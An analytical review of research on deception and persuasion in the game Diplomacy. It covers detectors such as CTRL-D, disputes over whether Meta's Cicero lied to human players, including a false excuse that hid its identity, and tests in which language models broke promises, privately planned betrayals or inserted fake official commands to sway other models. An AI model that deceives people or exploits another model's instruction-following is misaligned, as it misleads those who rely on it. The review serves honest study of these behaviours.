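Niculae and colleagues say that their models detected signs of betrayal that skilled human players had missed. That is true of these cases, but the comparison is unfair to people because the researchers selected friendships in which the victim was still helping the betrayer just before the attack. If a player had seen a betrayal coming and stopped helping in time, the case would probably not have qualified.

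### Lies marked by the players

A hostile move doesn't prove that anyone lied. Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, got closer to the speaker's intentions by asking senders to mark whether each message was a lie. Recipients marked whether they believed it. Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages from the twelve games (4.9%) as lies.

Because lies were rare, someone who believed every message would have been right 95.1% of the time while catching no lies. Recipients caught about 20% of the lies, and only about 25% of the messages they suspected were in fact lies. At those rates, among 1,000 messages containing 49 lies, recipients would catch 10 lies, miss 39 and wrongly suspect about 30 honest messages. Their accuracy would be about 93%, lower than if they had believed every message.

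Precision and recall measure the recipients' performance better. Their precision was 25%, about five times what they would have achieved by suspecting messages at random. Peskov and colleagues also trained a neural network on the messages, their context and the players' relative strength, and it did about as well as the recipients.

### Checking a proposal against the players' interests

A proposal can be suspicious because of what it asks the listener to do, even if the wording seems normal. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL-D, a detector that uses the part of Cicero that evaluates positions to estimate how much the listener could lose by going along with a proposal.

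In their main example, Italy has a unit in Trieste and is fighting Turkey. Austria, Italy's ally, says that Turkey is about to attack Serbia and asks Italy to support the Austrian unit there. CTRL-D checks the request in four steps:

1. It translates the message into orders. Austria will hold in Serbia, and Italy will support it from Trieste.
2. It considers what else the players might do. Italy could attack Vienna, and Austria could attack Trieste.
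3. It uses Cicero's evaluations to compare the results of these choices, which gives the three numbers below.
4. A neural network combines the three numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording, produced by the language model BERT, and estimates the probability that the message is deceptive.

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's gain from giving support instead of attacking Vienna, if Austria keeps its word | 0.054 |
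| Switch | Italy's loss if it gives support and Austria attacks Trieste instead of holding | 0.102 |
| Edge | Austria's gain when it attacks Trieste if Italy gives support instead of attacking Vienna | 0.011 |

The proposal looks good for Italy if Austria is honest, but if Austria betrays Italy, Italy would lose almost twice as much as it hopes to gain. CTRL-D classifies the proposal as deceptive.

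CTRL-D mainly measures how exposed the listener is, and an honest ally's request can leave the listener just as exposed. None of the three numbers directly measures Austria's temptation to break its word. That would require comparing what Austria gets by attacking Trieste with what it gets by holding as promised, assuming Italy gives support in both cases. In the earlier payoff table, the same comparison, 3 against 2, made Italy's promise hard to believe.

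Wongkamjan and colleagues trained CTRL-D on part of the data from Peskov's twelve games and tested it on 1,000 other messages from those games, 80 of them lies. They compared it with the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, which received the board position, the messages and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders. In one version, Llama judged directly whether a message was deceptive, and in the other it checked whether the predicted orders fitted what the sender had said.

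| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients in Peskov's games | 25.2% | 20.3% | 0.225 |
| Peskov's neural network | 26.3% | 17.1% | 0.207 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 9.5% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Llama, comparison with predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% | 0.090 |
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% | 0.380 |
| CTRL-D with proposals translated by people | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0.457 |
| CTRL-D, only on messages that propose moves | 86.8% | 41.3% | 0.560 |

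Llama's direct judgments flagged 45.5% of all messages, including 412 honest ones. Their precision was barely better than the 8% that random flagging would have given. Llama often treated a difference between a player's words and Cicero's prediction as a sign of lying, although a player usually has several reasonable moves.

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised only one false alarm. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could translate into orders, and it mistranslated the proposals in the other 20. Many lies in Diplomacy are not about particular moves. For example, one player in Peskov's games lied by writing, "I am a bit new at this stuff, sorry".

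The 95% precision is impressive, but it is based on only 20 warnings. The training and test messages also came from the same games, so the network may have learned some habits of individual players. The researchers didn't report results for the same network without the three numbers, so it's unclear how much Cicero's evaluations helped.

CTRL-D was also tested on messages from Meta's much larger collection of webDiplomacy games. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and reviewers who compared each flagged proposal with the sender's final orders agreed with 72.7% of the warnings. They agreed with 28.2% of the warnings from the version of Llama that used predicted orders. This test measured broken commitments, since nobody had asked the senders whether they were lying. The reviewers looked only at flagged messages, so the test couldn't show how many broken commitments CTRL-D had missed.

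### What a false alarm costs

CTRL-D's one false alarm in Peskov's games was a message from Germany to Russia. Germany passed on a request from Austria to put pressure on Warsaw, suggested a Russian move into Galicia and promised not to interfere. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. If Russia had acted on a warning, it might have given up a good move and treated a helpful neighbour as an enemy.

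Whether a player should act on a warning depends on the warning's precision and on what is at stake. Austria's payoffs in the table above are the same as in the earlier calculation, so it should again attack only if it is more than 60% sure that Italy will keep its promise. Suppose Austria spots lies as well as the recipients in Peskov's games did, and Italy keeps its promise whenever it is sincere. When Austria suspects a lie, there is still a 75% chance that Italy is honest, so Austria should attack anyway. Attacking would gain it 0.75 centres on average, while guarding Vienna would gain nothing. If the warning came from CTRL-D, even at the lower precision of 72.7%, Italy would have only a 27% chance of being honest, and Austria would lose about 1.6 centres on average by attacking.

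Wongkamjan and colleagues want such warnings to make players question a proposal, not to decide for them. A player who has doubts can often ask another question or look for a move that is safe whether or not the promise is kept, which gives up less than abandoning an ally.

Acting on a false alarm can also make the suspicious player break a promise. If Austria agrees to attack Turkey but stays behind to guard Vienna, an honest Italy wastes its support and sees only that Austria broke its promise. If Italy were one of Kramár's Sanctioning Agents and the attack were part of a contract, Italy would spend the rest of the game trying to stop Austria from winning.

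## Whether Cicero persuades and deceives

Cicero could break a promise for a fairly small gain, yet its developers describe it as honest. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta's website lists honesty among Cicero's strengths as a player. But in *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of its league games and called Cicero "an expert liar". SciTechDaily later quoted Park as saying that Meta "failed to train its AI to win honestly". Meta did not contest the claim but called Cicero "purely a research project", according to *AI systems are already deceiving us*, an AFP story on Briefly.

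Part of the disagreement is about what honesty requires. Meta's researchers designed Cicero to write messages that match the orders it is planning at that moment. Park and colleagues also expect a player to keep its promises afterwards. A program can meet Meta's standard and still betray its allies all the time if it changes its plans after writing to them. But Park and colleagues quote a member of Meta's team as saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally, and they are right to reject this claim, because Cicero's planner will choose to attack an ally whenever the attack looks advantageous enough.

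### A promise about the North Sea

The most serious charge is premeditated deception. In one league game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection against any such invasion. England believed the promise, and Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* adds that Cicero approached Germany first. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

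The transcript shows only what Cicero wrote. Cicero recomputed its plan with every message, so each message could have had a different plan behind it. At least three explanations fit the transcript.

| Explanation | Plan when Cicero writes to Germany | Plan when it writes to England | Plan when it writes to Germany again | Why it sends England the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premeditation | Attack | Attack | Attack | The promise leaves England exposed |
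| Change of plan | Attack | Peace with England | Attack | The promise matches the plan at that moment |
| Language error | Attack | Attack | Attack | The language model contradicts the plan and the filters miss it |

Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. That rules out a single change of mind, but Cicero might have changed its plan twice. A friendly message from England could have made peace look better, and a message from Germany could then have made the attack look better again. Changing plans twice within a few minutes would seem very erratic in a person, but it would be fairly normal for Cicero, which recalculates its plan from scratch each time using the board and the conversations.

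Meta's setup made such reversals more likely. To answer quickly, Brown and colleagues used a separate machine for each of Cicero's six conversations. A new message from Germany did not interrupt the machine writing to England, so its plan could be slightly outdated.

For premeditation, some part of Cicero would have to choose the promise because of its effect on England. The only part that does anything like this is the filter that estimates how a message will change the listener's orders. Suppose Cicero plans to attack, and success would give it an expected score of 0.20 and failure 0.15. The filter compares eight possible messages, which might include these:

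| Message to England | Chance that England defends | Expected score for Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Hints at the attack | 90% | 0.155 |
| Asks a harmless question | 60% | 0.170 |
| Promises to defend England | 30% | 0.185 |

A gap of 0.007 between the best and worst messages is enough to trigger the filter, but it removes only the three worst and doesn't favour the best of the rest. It would probably remove the hint, but the false promise would have no better chance of being sent than the harmless question. The filter against contradictions should make the promise even less likely, since people who promise to defend a neighbour don't usually attack it. Cicero can therefore send a useful lie, but it doesn't search for one. This is a weaker conclusion than Park and colleagues' claim that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance.

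A language error is also plausible. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. They also note that people rarely reveal hostile intentions, so the language model had few examples of what to write when Cicero planned to attack the listener. This promise was also conditional, and an intent is a list of orders that cannot express "if anyone invades", so the plan may have had little effect on what the model wrote.

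A log of Cicero's intents would show whether it was planning peace when it wrote to England. Park and colleagues base their argument on the messages and do not report the intents. Given how Cicero works, a change of plan or a language error seems more likely than planned deception, but we can't tell from the transcript.

The result for England was the same either way. Park and colleagues deliberately define deception without reference to the deceiver's beliefs or goals, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition is reasonable for people who have to deal with such a program, but "systematic" implies a regular pattern, and a few striking examples from 40 games don't show how often Cicero misled people.

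### Excuses and silence

Park and colleagues' other examples are easier to explain. In one game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. A change of plan would account for the broken commitment. The explanation may be true, since Cicero does predict attacks, but the language model receives only orders, not the reasons for them, and it wrote the kind of thing players say after a stab.

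In another game, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Players in the training data often chat about their personal lives, so the language model can invent such remarks, which Brown and colleagues list among its known faults. They blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but this message got through. It was unrelated to any plan on the board, but it was false and helped to hide that the player was talking to a program, which Meta had also chosen not to reveal during the games.

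Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* that it generally did not lie about its plans. When it was about to stab a player or do something else the player would dislike, it usually stopped writing to them. The language model produced messages that were honest about the plan, and the filters rejected them all because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position. Cicero also sometimes failed to reply when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

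On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise and say that it would have changed its orders if it had seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from people, who often say such things after a silence. Players frequently accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero, at least if it didn't use it repeatedly on the same player.

Zijlstra gives a strategic reason for keeping Cicero's messages in line with its plans. Each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar later, so a good player lies sparingly. His account supports Meta's claim that Cicero's statements about its plans were mostly honest, but it also shows that this honesty doesn't rule out deception. The silence kept the victim from learning about the attack, and the excuse was false, yet neither would count as a broken commitment. The account is one person's recollection, and Zijlstra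 doesn't say how often any of this happened.

### Comparing plans, promises and orders

Wongkamjan and colleagues set out to measure how often Cicero broke its word and how often it changed other players' plans. They compared the orders a player planned before talking to anyone that turn, the orders mentioned in messages, and the orders the player finally gave.

Let *a* be an order mentioned in a message. The two measures are:

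- **Broken commitment:** player *i* tells player *j* that *i* will carry out *a*, but *a* is not among *i*'s final orders. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a commitment.
- **Persuasion:** player *i* suggests *a* to player *j*. The order is not in *j*'s initial plan, but it is among *j*'s final orders.

Suppose England suggests that Germany move a fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, and Germany agrees.

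| Germany's plan before talking | Germany's final order | Has Germany broken a commitment? | Has England persuaded Germany? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the North Sea | Move to Sweden | No | Yes |
| Move to Sweden | Move to Sweden | No | No |
| Attack Norway | Attack Norway | Yes | No |
| Move to Sweden | Move to Denmark | Yes | No |

If Germany always meant to attack Norway, it was presumably lying when it agreed, but if it ended up in Denmark, it may have been sincere. The measure treats both cases alike, so it can't show whether a player that broke a commitment was lying when it made it.

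People entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and the researchers took Cicero's initial plans from its logged intents. To find the orders mentioned in messages, they trained a program to translate English into abstract meaning representation, a structured notation for the meaning of a sentence. This is difficult because players leave much out. Of the 8,878 utterances the researchers had annotated, about half contained nothing about moves, and only 598 gave complete information. The rest depended on what the players could see on the board, such as which unit "I'll support you there" referred to.

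### Twenty-four games with a known bot

The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and copies of Cicero played the remaining countries. In total, people filled 69 of the 168 seats. Most games lasted 14 movement turns, with ten minutes for each. Cicero sent 20,270 messages and people sent 7,395.

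Meta had not told Cicero's league opponents which games included a program, but Wongkamjan and colleagues told everyone in advance that they would be playing with one. They asked people to guess which players were Cicero, to mark their own messages as true, false or neutral, and to mark incoming messages they thought were lies. People became good at spotting Cicero, and their average F1 score for identifying it rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end.

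Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held most of the seats, so it would have won about 14 even if every seat had had an equal chance. Whichever country it played, it also finished with more supply centres on average than people playing that country. The gap was only 0.2 centres for Italy, but it was 5.8 for Turkey and 6.9 for Austria.

The table gives the main results for honesty and persuasion. The broken commitments are those that the researchers' software detected.

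| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.22% | 8.6% |
| Person to a person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.54% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The evidence on persuasion is stronger. Cicero and people both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but people were almost twice as successful as Cicero when the listener was a person.

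People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These judgments are weak evidence about Cicero's honesty, because people were very poor at detecting lies. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies. People may have suspected Cicero more because it made mistakes, or because they knew it was a program.

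People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of people's messages were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people. However, they divided both counts by all the messages people sent, and people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. The difference is still large when the two sets of messages are counted separately, with lies making up 5.3% of messages to Cicero and 2.0% of messages to people. The researchers think people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. That would have been a sensible guess, since Cicero keeps no separate record of who has deceived it.

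### How reliable the comparison is

Cicero's lower rate of broken commitments per message partly reflects how much it wrote. It sent about 205 messages per seat, while people sent about 107. Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per seat in each game, and people broke about 1.4. The best comparison would be the share of commitments each side broke, but the researchers don't report how many commitments either side made. Their results don't support calling Cicero unusually dishonest, but they don't clearly show that it was more honest than people either.

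The software also made many mistakes. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39 broken commitments, and experts agreed with 20 of them, a precision of 0.51. It missed eight others, so its recall was 0.71. If those rates were the same for Cicero and people, the true number of broken commitments would be about 28% lower than the table shows for both. But the software may have made mistakes more often for one than the other, which could change the comparison.

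One mistake shows why the task is hard. Turkey offered Italy a deal on the condition that Italy retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy replied that it would retreat there if Turkey dislodged it from Serbia. The software read this as a promise to move to Serbia and recorded a broken commitment when Italy didn't. It also looked back only one message, so it missed agreements reached over longer conversations. And it looked only for specific moves, so when a person playing Italy falsely told Cicero, playing Turkey, that Italy was open to an alliance, the software had nothing to compare with Italy's orders.

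The players' own labels support the distinction between lying and breaking a commitment. In a sample of 1,611 messages from people, experts judged 16 to be deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of those as lies. In one of the other 13, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true and then moved there. Wongkamjan and colleagues think some players were honest when they wrote and broke their word later, as Cicero may have done with England over the North Sea.

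The persuasion measure was more accurate, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72, but it is narrow. It doesn't count convincing a neighbour to stick with a plan that helps both players, or general reassurance, such as the excuse that Zijlstra describes, which may stop a player from retaliating without prompting any particular order. There were also few successes. At the reported rates, Cicero persuaded people roughly 60 times across all 24 games, and people persuaded each other roughly 40 times.

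Cicero may have rarely persuaded people because its messages were unconvincing or because people were unwilling to listen to a machine. By the end of the first turn, many players had a fair idea of who was Cicero. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and only 17% said the same of the AI players. The 10.9% success rate probably reflects both problems, and it might have been higher in Meta's league, where people didn't know which games included a program.

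The games were also fast. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that longer turns might have improved communication, particularly for inexperienced players, who could be overwhelmed by messages early on. The 24 games covered the seven countries unevenly, with people playing France 14 times but England only five.

### Taking away Cicero's words

If Cicero persuaded people so seldom, its conversations may have had little to do with its victories. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and four could not. The researchers ran 60 games with each of three kinds of message:

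- normal English messages
- only the information about moves that their software could extract from the messages
- random messages from old games, matched to the sender, recipient and year

They then estimated how the kind of message and the country affected the final number of supply centres. Playing France instead of Russia, the middling country, added 2.8 centres (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best kind of message, which was limited to moves, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). The estimated effect of playing France instead of Russia was therefore about 14 times that of using the best kind of message instead of random ones.

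The interval for messages includes zero, so this test found no clear benefit from sending meaningful messages rather than random ones. It is weaker evidence about the difference between talking and silence. Copies of Cicero are also unusual recipients, since Brown and colleagues had already found that sending Cicero more messages made almost no difference to the result. Against agents that imitate people, however, silent programs did poorly even when their tactics were excellent. People are presumably somewhere in between, since they respond to friendly messages but can also recognise nonsense.

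Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, takes a harsher view in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He calls what Cicero says during a game "garbage" and says it doesn't reflect what Cicero is doing. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the low rate of broken commitments, although a program can write a lot of nonsense without promising a particular move.

Planning clearly mattered more than fluent conversation. When Brown and colleagues put one imitation agent, which could talk but didn't plan, among six copies of Cicero, it scored 4.5%, less than a third of an equal share. One copy of Cicero among six imitation agents scored 32.0%. Much of Cicero's success against people probably also came from predicting their orders and choosing good orders in response. Cicero used people's messages to predict their moves, so it could benefit from conversation even when it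 persuaded nobody. Judging by its support orders in the league, its own messages also seem to have improved its coordination a little.

None of these experiments shows how many games Cicero would have won against people if it had said less. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed testing this directly by running five to ten more games against people in the same set-up, but limiting Cicero's messages mostly to information about moves.

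## How general-purpose language models play Diplomacy

A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, is given a description of the board and the messages from other players, and it works out in words what those players are likely to do. It has no planner like Cicero's, which gives a probability to each set of orders that a rival might choose. All it has learned about Diplomacy comes from its general training.

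In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), models without special training played a variant in which each power divides its effort between conquest and the welfare of its own people. Language models still needed preparation for the standard game. Richelieu, which Guan and colleagues presented in 2024, improved by playing against itself, and DipLLM needed a little fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task. Duffy and colleagues avoided both self-play and fine-tuning by giving the model a better description of the game. Their harness, the software that turns the game into text and the model's replies into orders, lets even a small model, with 24 billion parameters, finish a game.

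### A board and a diary in text

The harness describes each unit's surroundings in a few lines. For an Italian army in Venice, these lines list the adjacent provinces, who controls them, and how far away the nearest foreign units and unowned supply centres are. The software calculates the routes, so the model doesn't have to work them out from the map. The model also receives a list of legal moves and its private records from earlier turns. These include a diary, a set of goals, and a rating of every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally.

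A turn has three stages:

1. The models write to each other, privately or to everyone, for several rounds.
2. Each model summarises the talks in its diary, updates its ratings and writes down what it intends to do, including whether it will keep the agreements it has made.
3. Each model explains its reasoning and gives its orders. If a reply is late or unusable, the harness tries again, and if that fails it orders the unit to hold.

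Unlike Cicero's intents, a diary can record motives and preserve grudges from one year to the next. But a rating such as "friendly" is too imprecise to replace a probability. In the earlier example, Austria should attack only if it is more than 60% sure of Italy's support, and "friendly" could mean 50% or 90%. The harness also doesn't calculate what Italy would gain from a betrayal, so the model has to work that out itself.

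Giving a model more information doesn't always improve its orders. In one test, a small model gave more successful orders when the researchers removed the previous turns' orders from the prompt it used to write new ones. The model probably lost little evidence about the other players, since DipNet predicted human orders almost as well without that history.

### France against six small models

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. A model's score was the number of years it survived plus its supply centres, with a bonus for winning early. A France that reached 1925 with 15 centres would score 25 + 15 = 40, while one that won in 1920 with 18 centres would score 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

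OpenAI's o3 came first with an average score of 41.2, just ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 with 40.6. Small models did worst. The models' scores correlated at 0.65 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, so models that people generally prefer also tended to be better at Diplomacy.

All the models made basic mistakes. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid. At 10%, a power with ten units loses about one order every turn.

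The prompt also strongly affected how the models played. Mistral-Small left its units holding 58.9% of the time with the first prompt, but only 24.1% after the researchers rewrote it to insist on attacking. With the same kind of attacking prompt, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. A score therefore reflects both the model and its prompt, and a model that seems peaceful may just lack the information that holding usually wastes a turn.

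The scores don't show how well these models would do against people. The six opponents were weak and identical, and France was one of the more successful countries in Wongkamjan's games between copies of Cicero.

### Whether friendships held o3 back

Although o3 and Kimi-K2 had almost the same score, other powers regarded them very differently. Most models become less popular as their armies grow, but o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when its army was large. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether this lowered its score, because a model with many friends might be reluctant to take their territory. When they repeated the games without messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points (p = 0.79) to 3.1 (p = 0.021). The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good.

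This is weak evidence that o3 treated its agreements as binding. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 points for the first gap and 1.3 for the second, so the increase of 2.45 points has a standard error of about 2.8 and could easily be due to chance.

Even if the increase is real, it has other possible explanations. For example, Kimi-K2 often threatened its neighbours, so losing the ability to message them may have hurt it more than it hurt o3. A better test would compare how often o3 took a centre from an ally when it had the chance, with and without messages.

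### Lies, apologies and fake commands

Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily one model could win over another. They set up a position in 1920 in which all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using a particular strategy. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini each tried every strategy in 20 trials, with Mistral-Small playing the other six powers. An attempt succeeded if a power raised its rating of Turkey at all after one phase of negotiation.

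Five of the strategies were reason, sincere apology, lying, appeals to empathy and appeals to fairness. For the sixth, Turkey added text to its messages that looked like an official command the recipient had to obey.

Lying and apologising worked much better than reason, empathy or fairness, which achieved very little. Lies succeeded 11% of the time and fake commands 31%. Fake commands also shifted ratings more than twice as far as the most successful ordinary strategy. GPT-4.1-mini had hardly any success without fake commands.

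The fake commands took advantage of a model's training to follow instructions, which is more like exploiting a security flaw than persuading a player. The apology result is easier to relate to ordinary play, since people often forgave Cicero when it apologised after ignoring them. But Wongkamjan's games tested persuasion by whether players changed their orders, and a better rating may not have that effect. A neighbour could start calling Turkey "unfriendly" instead of "enemy" and still attack it. All the recipients were copies of one small model, and other models may be harder to fool.

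### The tactics of successful players

Games between people offer better evidence about which kinds of message are associated with success. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to label the messages in 4,000 webDiplomacy games for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, paying compliments, offering reassurance and expressing personal thoughts. In a test on 128 messages, language models' labels agreed moderately well with those of three experts, and better than crowd workers' labels did.

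Players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more centres that year. However, players who write a lot use more of every tactic, so the researchers also ran a regression that controlled for message length.

| Tactic | Correlation with centres gained | Regression coefficient, allowing for length |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Sharing information | 0.18 | −0.15 |
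| Offering reassurance | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Expressing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with success, but the other three tactics in the table no longer were. The coefficients call for some caution in interpretation because the regression also allowed each tactic's effect to vary with length.

The strongest correlation, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in centres gained. Li and colleagues used the tactics and message length to predict whether a player would gain centres, and were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers with the same number of centres, most clearly when they had five or six. This doesn't prove that the messages helped them win, because a player with good prospects may attract more allies and so have more to discuss.

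The researchers then gave three small language models 1,000 situations from the human games and had them write the next message. They calculated how often each model used each tactic per sentence and compared the results with those of human players. Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human profile. A version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, and differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models offered less reassurance and expressed fewer personal thoughts than people did.

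Fine-tuning on messages from people who went on to gain centres made the models' profiles more human, though they still had difficulty with reassurance and personal thoughts. The models didn't play any games, so it is unclear whether they became better negotiators. There is some reason to doubt it, because among people, reassurance was associated with smaller gains after controlling for length. A model that learned to reassure others as often as people do might be copying an unhelpful habit.

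### How often the models broke promises

Language models playing Diplomacy first attracted wide attention in June 2025, when Every, a company that publishes newsletters and makes AI tools, streamed games between them. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, which played seven at a time. The company wrote in its launch article that the most successful models had learned to lie and betray. On the project's Product Hunt page, its makers called o3 a master manipulator and reported that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing.

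These are impressions from watching games, and the makers gave no rates to support them. "Learned" is misleading, because the models weren't trained on the games. Duffy and colleagues later found that most models rated their relations with other powers much lower as they gained centres, but Claude Opus 4 did not, which fits the description of Claude. A friendly rating doesn't prove that a model keeps its word, though, and neither Claude nor o3 was among the four models whose promises the researchers checked.

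Those four models each played eight games as France. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, identified France's promises and compared them with its next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2% on average, and Kimi-K2 broke the largest, 51.2%. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise.

| Share of promises broken | Staying neutral | Defence, such as non-aggression | Joint attack | Support |
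|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how their promises would limit them strategically, and broke the most limiting ones. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, but to give support it has to write an order that exactly matches another unit's move. The researchers had found that models often got support orders wrong. A unit with an invalid order holds, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

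Promises of neutrality are a better guide to betrayal, because a unit that holds by mistake doesn't break them. Kimi-K2 broke these promises almost three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also proposed more joint attacks, which raised its overall rate of broken promises, but this explains little of the difference between the two models. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

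The GPT-4o judge is another source of error. To check its reliability, the researchers had three copies with different settings judge the same 50 messages, and the copies agreed 84% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore fairly consistent, but copies of one model may all make the same mistakes.

These rates also don't show that the models were less honest than Cicero, because Cicero's much lower rate was a share of all its messages rather than of its promises. Shi (2026), in a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that research on deception between language models lacks shared benchmarks and vocabulary. Duffy tested models from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

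Formal pledges would remove the need for a judge. Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an online league running in 2026, lets a power attach a pledge to its messages, for example to keep the peace or stay out of a province. Software checks the orders and marks any breach on the map as a stab. Players can still mislead each other in the rest of the message. Claude plays for every competitor and only the prompts differ, so the league could show how much a prompt changes one model's honesty, but not which models are most honest.

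### Whether private notes reveal intentions

A player's private notes can help distinguish a lie from a change of mind or a mistake if the player writes them before making a promise.

| Private plan before the message | Message to Italy | Final order | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Italy | Promises peace | Attacks Italy | A lie |
| Keep the peace | Promises peace | Attacks Italy | A change of mind |
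| Support Italy | Promises support | Invalid, so the unit holds | A mistake |
| None recorded | Promises peace | Attacks Italy | Unclear |

In the Diplomacy harness, a model records its intentions after each round of talks. If it writes that it will break an agreement, it may have decided to do so only after agreeing. The prompt also includes a direct question about whether the model will keep its agreements, which might suggest breaking them.

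In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded in autumn 1906 that Italy withdraw two armies, and offered to send a French army to Tuscany instead of attacking. Italy complied. In spring 1908, France invaded and wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy". The 1908 entry explains why France attacked then, but it doesn't show that France was already planning the attack in 1906.

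*When Agents Lie* describes an experiment with a more useful order of steps, in which language models wrote a private plan each round, then announced publicly what they would do, and then acted. Three models played six simple games for ten rounds. When they departed from their announcements, they had usually planned to do so. In the games with the most deception, the private plan contained the departure more than 90% of the time. One of these games was El Farol, in which players choose whether to visit a bar that is only enjoyable if it isn't crowded. A player who falsely announces a visit may persuade others to stay away.

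These cases are much closer to lying than most of the promises people broke in Wongkamjan's games, where senders had usually marked their messages as true. But the same model could be completely honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another, so *When Agents Lie* gives little support for calling a model honest or dishonest in general. When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gap of up to 5 points appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

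*So Long Sucker*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on 162 games played by four models in January 2026. John Nash and three colleagues designed the game in 1950, and a player can win only by betraying allies. The models could write private thoughts that the other players didn't see, though some wrote none. The post reports 107 cases in which these thoughts contradicted what a model said in public. In one, a model privately planned to eliminate another player, Yellow, while publicly inviting Yellow to work with it.

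OpenAI's GPT-OSS played 146 games without using its private channel for notes. *So Long Sucker* suggests that the model was "bullshitting" rather than lying, using Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without caring whether what one says is true. That may be right, but the lack of notes is poor evidence for it. People can plan a lie without writing it down, and a language model might also do so in calculations that never appear as text.

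Even clear notes may influence the model's decision as well as report it. In the Diplomacy harness, the model rereads its diary before giving orders, so writing "I will take Rome" could make it more likely to attack. Experiments by Lorè and colleagues showed that even an irrelevant sentence can change how a small model plays. It is reasonable to call the diary's contents an intention if they guide the orders, much as a person's written plan can be one, but they may be only a plausible story if the model would have given the same orders whatever the diary contained.

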